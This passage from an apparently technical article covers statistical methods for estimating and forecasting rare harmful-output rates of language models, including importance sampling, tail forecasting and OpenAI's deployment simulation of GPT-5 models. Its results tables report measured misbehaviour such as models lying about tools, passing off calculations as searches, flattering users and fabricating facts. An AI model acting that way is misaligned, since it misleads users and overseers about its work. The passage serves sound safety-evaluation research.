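In one PRISM sample, smoothing narrowed the intervals most in the quarter of categories with the least precise direct estimates, from an average of 15 points to 7. Coverage stayed close to the nominal 95%, at 93% to 95% on the benchmark and 94% to 96% on PRISM. These figures are averages over categories, so they can stay close to 95% even if the intervals for one dangerous category never contain the true value. If that happened in a PRISM category of average size, overall coverage would fall by only about 1.5 points.

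The tests also excluded the conditions that make rare harms hard to estimate. Kawano and colleagues left out a task type on which phi-4 answered every question correctly. From the comparison in each benchmark sample, they also dropped any category whose labels all agreed, because its estimated variance was zero. On average, this removed 0.6 of the 34 categories. At a rate of 20 per 100,000, half of all categories with 3,500 labels would contain no harmful turn and would also be dropped. Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing may be even more useful for rare outcomes. This is plausible because direct estimates are so poor there, but they did not test it on either dataset.

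A fitted regression can give an estimate even for a category with no labels, in which case the estimate is the regression's prediction. Kawano and colleagues consider it an open question when such estimates are reliable.

### Using the random sample to choose a model

An evaluator with real traffic can't compare the candidate estimates with the true rates. The evaluator also can't determine which to choose from standard errors alone, because smoothing adds some bias to reduce variance, and a standard error calculated under the model is reliable only if the model is right.

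Kawano and colleagues use the random sample to judge the models. They randomly divide the labels in each category into five parts, so that each part is also a small random sample. They fit each model on four parts, compare its estimates with the direct estimates from the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. The average squared difference is the ordinary cross-validation score. It ranks the models well but greatly overstates their errors, because direct estimates from a fifth of the labels are very noisy.

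Subtracting the spread among the five held-out estimates removes only part of this noise. All five come from the same sample, so if it happens to include too many harmful turns, they tend to be too high together, and the spread among them doesn't measure this shared error. An estimate that follows the sample closely then looks better than it is. In the worked case, the direct estimate has an expected squared error of 1,600 and the smoothed one 320. The partly corrected score would be 0 for the direct estimate (1,600 too low) and 1,280 for the smoothed one (960 too high), so the evaluator would wrongly pick the direct estimate. Kawano and colleagues remove this error too, by calculating how strongly each candidate moves with the sample and adjusting its score accordingly.

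They applied the finished score to a single PRISM sample with seven candidates.

| Candidate | Score from one sample | Typical error over 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 2.90 | 2.51 |
| Tuned, judge only | 2.75 | 2.42 |
| Smoothed, judge only | 2.43 | 2.25 |
| Tuned, judge and response features | 2.39 | 2.15 |
| Smoothed with taxonomy, judge only | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| Smoothed with taxonomy, judge and response features | 1.72 | 1.72 |
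| Smoothed, judge and response features | 1.09 | 1.53 |

The score ranked all seven methods correctly, although it understated the top-ranked method's error. Over 100 samples, the reported error of the chosen method was 1.07 times its true error. Ordinary cross-validation chose about as well but reported four times the true error. Fitting on half the labels and testing on the other half also chose about as well but reported 2.6 times the true error.

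This validation needs a random sample, and it measures performance across categories, not within each one. In the worked case, each held-out part would contain 700 labels and give an estimate with a standard error of about 89 per 100,000, far too large to distinguish a true rate of 100 from one of 20. The score can show that smoothing reduces overall error, but not that a particular rare category is safe.

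### The dispute over relying on models

Survey statisticians have argued for decades about how far to trust a fitted model. Royall argues for prediction using a sample of 32 American hospitals, which discharged 3.1 patients per bed in a month. A hospital outside the sample with 400 beds therefore probably discharged about 1,240. Nobody would apply the same ratio if the remaining hospitals were in France, even if a random draw had left out the French ones by bad luck. In Royall's view, the prediction depends on whether the unseen hospitals resemble the seen ones, and a random draw doesn't establish that for the sample at hand. Royall lists small-area estimation among the problems that randomisation alone handles poorly.

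In 1983 Hansen, Madow and Tepping replied with a simulation. They drew stratified random samples that favoured large units, as business surveys do, and analysed them with a slightly wrong model whose error routine checks would not easily detect. According to Rao, the model's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time with samples of 100, while model-assisted intervals contained it 94.4% of the time.

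Royall's own formulas show how such a failure can arise. Suppose an evaluator assumes that the chance of harm is proportional to the risk score, but 4 harmful turns per 100,000 occur regardless of the score. If the average score in the sample is five times that in the log, the usual ratio estimate misses four-fifths of these turns, or 3.2 per 100,000. If the standard error is also 3.2 per 100,000, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate about 83% of the time. More labels narrow the interval but don't reduce the bias, so coverage falls to 48% with four times the labels and 2% with sixteen times. *Sample survey theory and methods* connects this weakness in large samples to a lack of design consistency. An estimate is design-consistent if it approaches the true value as the random sample grows, whether or not the model is right.

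Royall accepts that a model can seriously mislead when it fails in a way the sample doesn't show. Royall's remedy is a balanced sample, whose average score matches the population's. This removes the error in the example above. Random selection has a good chance of producing approximate balance, so Royall values it for choosing the sample but still bases the inference on the model.

Little replied to the 1983 paper by proposing to use only models that give design-consistent estimates for the chosen design. For instance, a model with a separate mean for each stratum gives the ordinary stratified estimate. Rao objects that statisticians don't know how to find such a model for every design, and that it is unclear how to get intervals that remain valid over repeated samples. Valliant, who favours models, points out that the usual design-based interval doesn't have its stated coverage when a random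 draw is visibly unbalanced, like the two shortest conversations in the six-turn log.

In *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, Little still prefers Bayesian models, with the strata and weights built into them. Little adds that design-based methods often depend on an implicit model too, and perform badly when that model is unrealistic, as in the story of Basu's elephants.

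The two sides disagree less about small categories than about large samples. Rao, who defends the design-based approach for large surveys, says models can play a vital role where a category has few or no observations. The Fay-Herriot estimate also avoids the failure in the 1983 simulation, because the weight on the direct estimate approaches 1 as labels accumulate. In the category with a true rate of 100, a hundred times as many labels would reduce the standard error from 40 to 4 and raise the weight to 0.96, and the smoothed estimate would average 97. A wrong model mainly distorts estimates for categories with few labels, which are the ones that need a model.

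Some statisticians would still avoid borrowing. Ferreira cites an argument by Estevao and Särndal that, for a wide class of design-consistent estimators, borrowing strength is not the best technique. Ferreira shows that a prediction rule fitted to the whole population may hardly improve the estimate for an unusual category, while a rule fitted within the category can improve it a great deal. But fitting a rule within the category requires enough labels there, and an evaluator with two harmful turns among 3,500 has almost nothing to fit it to.

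### Pinterest's surrogate for experiments

Pinterest has compared a fitted model with direct measurement on live traffic. The company runs hundreds of experiments at once, each showing different versions of the site to different groups of users. It wants to know how each version changes the share of views going to a given kind of content. Labelling a new sample for every group would be expensive, and each batch takes 10 to 24 hours. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) describes a substitute that needs no new labels.

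An existing classifier gives every image a score between 0 and 1, which they divide into ten equal ranges. From one labelled random sample of the whole site, they estimate the share of views in each range that belong to the category. For each experimental group, they then calculate

estimated rate = Σ (share of the group's views in the range) × (rate in the range)

The shares come from complete logs, so they have no sampling error. The rates come from the site-wide sample. Using them for a particular group assumes that images with the same score are equally likely to belong to the category in every group. Checks suggested that these rates were fairly stable across groups of users.

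To test the method, they also labelled separate random samples from some experiments. In one experiment, Pinterest removed images that scored above a threshold for one of two categories. (Xu and colleagues altered the published figures for confidentiality, so they are only illustrative.)

| | Direct measurement | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1, normal site | 3.61% | 3.81% |
| Category 1, filtered | 2.91% | 2.78% |
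| Change, percentage points | −0.70 | −1.03 |
| Category 2, normal site | 1.32% | 1.36% |
| Category 2, filtered | 1.01% | 0.87% |
| Change, percentage points | −0.31 | −0.49 |

Both methods found a clear fall, but the surrogate overstated it by about half in each category. Xu and colleagues state that every surrogate estimate lies within the 95% interval of the direct one, but the last estimate, 0.87%, is below the direct interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. Sampling error could explain much of the disagreement. A filter could also cause it, if the site replaces the removed images with similar ones that score just below the threshold. Low-scoring images would then belong to the category more often than they did in the site-wide sample, and the surrogate would not account for this. The same error would be worse for a language model trained by its developer to lower its risk scores, because harmful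 responses that no longer score highly would look like an improvement.

In a second experiment, Pinterest changed only the design of an icon, and neither method found a significant change. A third experiment targeted a small part of category 1. Measured directly, prevalence fell from 3.83% to 3.67%, which was not statistically significant. The surrogate showed an average daily fall of about 0.16 percentage points, and the daily differences were so consistent that the p-value was close to zero.

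That p-value is less impressive than it looks because Xu and colleagues hold the rate in each score range fixed when they compare days, so the daily differences reflect only changes in the distribution of scores. The test shows that the filtered group saw fewer high-scoring images, which the logs record almost without error. Whether the group saw less of the unwanted content still depends on the assumption about equal scores, and any error in that assumption could recur every day. Regular direct samples from a few randomly chosen experiments would show how large this error usually is.

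## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

A fitted model can help with a small category because other categories contain harmful turns to learn from, but the whole sample may contain no cases of the rarest harms. Suppose the model in the running example produces one severe kind of harm about once in 10 million turns. A random sample of 50,000 turns has a 0.5% chance of containing a case. By the rule of three, a sample with no cases shows only that the rate is below 6 per 100,000, a bound 600 times the true rate.

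An evaluator who can run the model can also have it answer each sampled prompt many times. Whether this helps depends on how the failures are distributed among prompts.

### Concentrated and diffuse failures

Failures are concentrated if a few prompts fail often, and diffuse if many prompts each fail seldom. Both patterns can produce the same rate.

| | Concentrated | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the log that can fail | 2 | 100,000 |
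| Elicitation probability of each | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harmful responses expected in the log | 1 | 1 |
| Prompts that can fail, expected in a sample of 50,000 | 0.01 | 500 |
| Chance of seeing a failure, 1 response per prompt | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of seeing a failure, 1,000 responses per prompt | 1% | 99% |

Generating more responses to each sampled prompt cannot reveal failures on prompts outside the sample. It reduces only the within-prompt variance, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the prediction variance. When failures are concentrated in a few prompts, the evaluator needs more prompts, or a risk score accurate enough to oversample the prompts likely to produce them.

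Models have diffuse failures, at least on harmful requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open models on 313 such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

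The two patterns can also occur together. The same study reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model, and the estimated elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. A request that almost never causes a failure may therefore have close rewordings that often do.

### Importance sampling over responses

In the diffuse version, sampling 1,000 responses to each of 50,000 prompts produces 50 million responses, of which about five are failures. Importance sampling can reduce the number of responses needed. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model in which failures are common, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

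For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes response x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model writes it. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is

Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where the sums run over all possible responses. The right-hand side is an average over responses from the altered model, so the evaluator can draw k of them and calculate

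estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xⱼ) × p(xⱼ)/q(xⱼ)

This is the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator with responses in place of turns. It is unbiased as long as the altered model can write every harmful response that the original can. It doesn't require a theory of why or when the model fails, because the randomness comes from the model's own sampling, whose probabilities are known. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, and the product of these is the probability of the whole response. The evaluator needs these probabilities from both models, which a developer has but an outside auditor often doesn't.

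Suppose a prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. If the original model answers it 500 times, there is a 95% chance that none of the responses is harmful. Now suppose the altered model writes every harmful response 2,000 times as often, so it fails 20% of the time. About 100 of its 500 responses are harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative error is about 9%. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million responses, 2,500 times as many, to reach the same relative error.

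Real gains are much smaller, because an altered model doesn't raise the probability of every harmful response by the same factor. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The study also measured how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts when asked harmless but leading questions. The advantage over direct sampling was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

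The evidence is weaker at 1 in 10,000 than at 1 in 1,000. The reference values came from 10,000 responses sampled directly for each request. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size contains one failure on average and no failures 37% of the time. The comparison left out requests whose samples contained no failures.

The test requests were not a sample of ordinary traffic either. To estimate the rate in a log, the evaluator would draw prompts at random, estimate each one's elicitation probability and average the results. If the same reduction applied to the diffuse version above, the evaluator would need 2.5 to 5 million responses instead of 50 million.

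Importance sampling does not correct grading mistakes. In the 1-in-10,000 example, a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise the average estimate to about 11 in 10,000, just as it would under direct sampling. Harmless responses have an average weight of about 1.25, which is 2,500 times the weight of a real failure, so a single false positive adds 25 in 10,000 to the estimate. People should therefore check the flagged responses with the largest weights first rather than discard them unread, because a large weight can also belong to a real failure that the altered model rarely produces.

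### How an unbiased estimate can miss by a factor of ten

Suppose a prompt can fail in two ways, and the altered model makes only one of them common.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the original model | 1 per 100,000 | 9 per 100,000 |
| Probability under the altered model | 20% | 1 per 100,000 |
| Weight of each occurrence | 0.00005 | 9 |

The true rate is 10 per 100,000. In a batch of 1,000 responses from the altered model, failure A occurs about 200 times and contributes 1 per 100,000 to the estimate. Failure B is missing from 99% of batches, so those batches give estimates close to 1 per 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. In the other 1%, a single occurrence of failure B adds 900 per 100,000 to the estimate. The estimates average exactly 10 per 100,000 over all batches, but no single batch gives an estimate near that.

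A typical batch gives the evaluator no warning. It contains 200 failures, and the usual formula gives a relative standard error of 6%, so the 95% interval is about 0.9 to 1.1 per 100,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and point out that it gets worse as responses get longer. A response's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. If the altered model gives each token of a particular failure a probability 1% lower than the original does, the weight is about 150 after 500 tokens and 23,000 after 1,000. Yang and colleagues test estimators by repeating each estimate many times on events whose probability is already known, because one run can easily miss the rare, large errors.

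Like a minimum sampling rate for turns, drawing half of the responses from the original model limits the weights. Each weight is then the original model's probability of the response divided by the average of the two models' probabilities, so it can't exceed 2. But this does little to find missing failures, and in the example, failure B would still be absent from 95% of batches.

### Weighting compared with extrapolation

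*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares weighting with a model-based alternative, using versions of the open model Qwen3-8B trained to write more secure code. In one task, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens and always takes the same time. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal something about the secret.

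They use a series of altered models, indexed by a number α. The model at an earlier stage of the security training is at α = 0, the more fully trained one is at α = −1, and failures become more common as α rises above zero. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a nearly straight line. The evaluator measures the failure rate at one value, α*, where failures are common, and follows the line down:

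estimated rate at β = (rate at α*) × exp(slope × (β − α*))

Here β is the value of α for the model of interest. The evaluator estimates the slope from the same batch. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over failing responses, of the rate at which each response's log-probability changes with α. The evaluator can calculate that rate for every failure in the batch.

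In their introductory example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at α* = 4.5, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 1.5, the estimate would be 14 per 100,000 at α = 0 and 3 per 100,000 at α = −1. An error of 0.1 in the slope would change the estimate at α = −1 by a factor of 1.7. Unlike weighting, the method also assumes that the line stays straight at lower values of α, where the batch contains no data.

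The comparison covered 41 targets, each with a rate known from direct sampling. The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct one for 37 of them. For 29 targets, the model had to write a single expression, and failures took only one form. On those targets, weighting was slightly more accurate than extrapolation when the altered model was chosen using a labelled pilot, with a typical error of a factor of 1.19 compared with 1.36, but it needed about four times as many labels.

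In the other 12, the model had to write a whole function, which can fail in several ways. The table lists seven of these targets, with each estimate as a multiple of the direct estimate. Coverage is the share of failing programs in the direct sample that also appeared among the altered model's failures.

| Direct rate per 100,000 | Coverage | Extrapolated | Weighted, same batch | Weighted, pilot-chosen model |
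|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 110 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| 720 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

Weighting was usually the more accurate method when the altered model produced nearly all of the target's failures, but it could be wrong by a factor of 20 to 80 when the altered model produced almost none of them. For the first target, the 95% interval ran only from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct rate. The estimate that was 11 times too high is an example of the opposite error, in which one rare failure happens to appear and dominates the result.

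The targets with rates of 10 and 8 per 100,000 show how coverage can fail. They are the model at two stages of training on one task, reading a file that may be malicious. The training taught the model to use a safe loading function. The failures in the direct samples all used it, and failed because they didn't handle an error that the malicious file caused. Between the two stages, the extrapolated rate fell about ninefold, from 8.6 to 1 per 100,000, while the direct rate hardly changed. This would be expected if extrapolation was estimating how often the model used the unsafe function, which the training suppressed, and not how often the remaining failure occurred. The close match at the earlier stage therefore seems partly due to luck.

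Getting more failures in the batch doesn't always make the estimate better. In a separate test on 35 targets, Reichherzer and colleagues moved α further from the original model. At two steps above α*, every weighted estimate was within a factor of three of the direct rate. At three steps, the typical error was only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single response had supplied 99% of that target's estimate at two steps, and that response did not occur in the batch at three steps.

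An auditor can't measure coverage without the large direct sample that these methods are meant to avoid. Calculating both estimates from the same batch gives a partial check, since a wide gap means at least one is wrong. For the first target in the table, they differ by a factor of 100. But for the third, they differ by only a factor of three, even though both are far too low.

### Sampling only from the original model

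Weighted ensemble sampling uses only the original model, not an altered one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method from physical simulations. The model writes many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure, then generates more continuations from the likelier groups and fewer from the others.

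Suppose four partial responses each have a weight of 1/4, and one looks promising. The method replaces that one with two copies, each with a weight of 1/8. It replaces the other three with two random draws from among them, each with a weight of 3/8. Each group keeps its total weight, so the weights still add up to 1. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses. It is unbiased however the method forms the groups, so a poor guess about which responses are promising only makes it less precise.

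A poor choice of groups can make the estimate much less efficient than direct sampling. In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text at a rate of about 1.2 per 100,000, and each run used 14,336 samples. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early in the response and a toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient, and with random groups 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 per 100,000, larger than the rate itself.

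The same test included the importance-sampling method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 per 100,000, compared with about 2.9 for direct sampling with the same number of responses. The 10- to 20-fold saving therefore doesn't carry over to every model and kind of failure.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. A model altered for the old definition may rarely produce responses that only the new one counts as harmful. Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of toxic text for another prompt and reused the existing samples. Direct sampling gave a rate of 29 per 100,000, while one weighted ensemble estimated 28.5 and importance sampling estimated 12.

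### Searching for rare prompts

Researchers have also applied importance sampling to prompts, which addresses concentrated failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared it with extrapolation from a model's internal activations, using very small models, random-token prompts, and single-token target outputs with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Both methods beat direct sampling, and importance sampling did best. But it has to find prompts that trigger the output, and Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that for the rarest outputs it often finds none and returns zero. When they compared estimators, the best choice depended on whether underestimates or overestimates were worse.

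These methods need a known probability for every prompt, which researchers can get by generating the prompts from a formula. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this to study extremely long or repetitive chatbot answers, and state that their results do not estimate how common such answers are in deployment. Real users' messages follow no known formula, but a random draw from a log of N turns picks each turn with probability 1/N, so importance sampling over prompts is then the same as oversampling risky turns.

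### Forecasting the worst prompt among many

Extrapolation can also cover prompts outside the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small test set and uses the highest values to forecast the highest value among many more prompts.

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail follows a straight line:

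log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Among n prompts, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share 1/n of prompts exceed. Setting S to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). (The published version of the formula for ψ(n) has the wrong sign before b.)

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest value is typically 1 in 10⁶ among 100 prompts and 1 in 10⁴ among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking by a third each time, it should be 2.67 among 10,000 prompts and 1.78 among 100,000, so the forecasts are about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. If the value for 1,000 prompts had been 1 in 10⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 would be about 1 in 3,000. A forecast based on ten scores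 can therefore vary widely between test sets.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which doesn't require generating outputs repeatedly. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

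Across all sizes of test set, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

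A smaller test generated 100 to 500 responses per prompt and counted those containing a key piece of the dangerous information, which is closer to what an evaluator would want to know. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* makes a similar forecast from importance-sampling estimates, and its predictions for unseen prompts were close. But the prompts were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random, so nearly every request had versions in both the test set and the set being forecast.

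The worst prompt is not always the main concern. Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers each of n prompts once:

aggregate risk = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

The product runs over the n prompts. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous. The forecast of this risk combines the test set's values with the fitted tail. With 1,000 test prompts, its average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

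All these forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test set. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when that distribution changes, and they warn that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

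## Predicting the rate for a later month or a new model

Forecasting the rate of a common harm, like forecasting the worst prompt, requires assuming that later prompts resemble the ones in the test set. If a random sample of last month's turns gives an estimate of 20 per 100,000 with a valid 95% interval, the interval applies only to last month. Next month's turns did not exist when the evaluator drew the sample, so each had an inclusion probability of zero.

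The rate can change even if the model does not. In the running example, the 1% of turns with the highest risk scores are harmful 1.6% of the time, and the other 99% are harmful 0.004% of the time. Suppose that a new group of users arrives, and next month 2% of turns are of the high-risk kind. If the model responds to each kind of turn exactly as before, the rate will be

0.02 × 1.6% + 0.98 × 0.004% = 0.036%

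or 36 per 100,000, nearly double. An evaluator who had graded all 10 million of last month's turns without error would still not have predicted this.

Any forecast assumes that the prompts, the model and its surroundings (such as the system prompt, tools and safety filters) stay similar. When a company replaces the model, the evaluator knows in advance that this assumption doesn't hold, and has to run the new model to find out how it responds.

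### How deployment simulation works

In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to do this, called deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw user turns uniformly at random from the current model's recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to and including that user message. This is the prefix.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response to each prefix, in a setup as close as possible to the live service.
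3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of categories.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each category and calculate the share of responses it flags. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, grade a random sample of the new model's real traffic with the same instructions, and compare.

The random draw gives an unbiased estimate of how often the grader would flag the new model if it answered every eligible prefix from the earlier period in the test setup. Using this estimate as a forecast requires assuming that the test setup matches the live service and that the new model will receive similar conversations. The prefixes also contain the old model's replies, which the new model's users will never see.

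The usual sampling interval does not cover errors in these assumptions. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce harassment in 36.5 of every 100,000 turns, but the observed rate was 63.4. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations collected from GPT-5.2, the sampling interval runs from about 29 to 46, which excludes the observed rate.

The comparison after release tests both assumptions, but it cannot show whether the grader's labels are right, because the same grader labels both sets of responses.

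### The test on four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others were kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the other models. They simulated each new model using prefixes from its predecessor's traffic, which gave three forecasts per category, or 60 in all. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

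They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes each category's rate will stay the same as under the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that OpenAI selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. These prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content.

When a category's observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 13. These counts pool all three releases and cover only the nine kinds of disallowed content. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the models' recorded failure rate on the hard prompts was always zero. The hard prompts therefore predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10.

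A developer does not know before release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 combinations of category and release, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 and the hard prompts in 9, so neither did much better than guessing. It is more useful to know how often the simulation is right when it predicts a large change. In the published rates, it predicted at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 of the 27 cases, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those.

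### How accurate the forecast rates were

Across the 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Both methods also have a median error of about a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports the same median error for the simulation over all the releases, and reports that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

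The table shows six of the 20 categories, in flagged turns per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

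The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which no forecast based on the previous rate could have done. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking (passing off a calculation in the browser as a search) by a factor of 21, predicting that the behavior would nearly disappear when it actually tripled.

For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count:

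score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The forecast rate is p, and K is the number of flagged turns among the N sampled after release. A lower score is better. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than the previous rate's. A sign-flip test reversed the signs of the categories' score differences in every possible combination. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real data did (a p-value of 0.66), so the test gives no evidence of an overall gain.

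This result depends heavily on a few common categories. Without the fabricated-facts category, the average would have favoured the simulation. The simulation's forecast was closer than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This difference is partly inevitable, since assuming no change is nearly correct when the rate hardly changes.

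Another reason is that the simulation has a fixed bias in some categories. For harassment, it gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, when the observed rate was 56.0. Its figure of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was therefore too low as well, although it correctly implied little change. An evaluator could scale the last observed rate by the simulated change:

56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54 per 100,000

This is much closer to the observed 63.4. The scaled forecast is off by a median factor of 1.25 from the published GPT-5.4 rates for the nine kinds of disallowed content that the hard prompts cover, compared with 1.49 for the plain simulation and 1.38 for the previous rate. Nine categories from one release are weak evidence, and the scaling works only if the test setup distorts both models' rates by the same factor.

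The simulation did better than the hard prompts, with a lower score in 6 of 9 categories. But turning results on hard prompts into a rate requires a fitted model, and Williams and colleagues fitted theirs to results from only three earlier AI models. They used a straight line on logarithmic scales for each category. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

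### Changes to the preregistered forecasts

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, keeping the same categories, hypotheses and scoring rule. The outcomes already existed by then, but nobody on the team looked at them until the next day.

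After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors. The code for the hard-prompt forecasts had a bug, and fixing it improved those forecasts. They had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate forecast look worse than it was. The table shows the result at each stage.

| Forecasts | Better than previous rate | p | Better than hard prompts | p |
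|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues state that the final comparison with the hard prompts is not confirmatory, although its p-value is below 0.05. They made only the March forecasts before release, as a developer would have to, and those forecasts did not significantly outperform either alternative. The later improvements to the simulation may well be real, but only a forecast for another release can confirm them.

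### Unfaithful setups and changed prompts

After a release, the developer can separate the two main sources of error by also running the new model on prefixes from its own traffic. For GPT-5.4,

forecast ÷ observed rate = (forecast ÷ rate on its own prefixes) × (rate on its own prefixes ÷ observed rate)

The first factor on the right compares two simulations that differ only in their prefixes, so it measures the effect of changed prompts. The second compares the simulation with the live service on the same kind of traffic, so it measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces the service. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below.

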